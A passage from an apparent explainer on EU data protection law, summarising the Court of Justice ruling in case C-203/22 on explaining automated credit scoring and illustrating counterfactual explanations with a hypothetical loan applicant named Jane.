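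The Court of Justice considered what this means for credit scoring in case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit wasn't good enough. The customer asked how the assessment worked.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

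The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Jane might be told that an average record on missed payments would have raised her score to 207 points, still 33 short, and that average income and savings as well would have raised it to 252, enough to get the loan. This explanation has only three factors, one fewer than the American list, and shows her how much each change would have mattered. It still leaves out her retirement, so she would have to ask about that separately.
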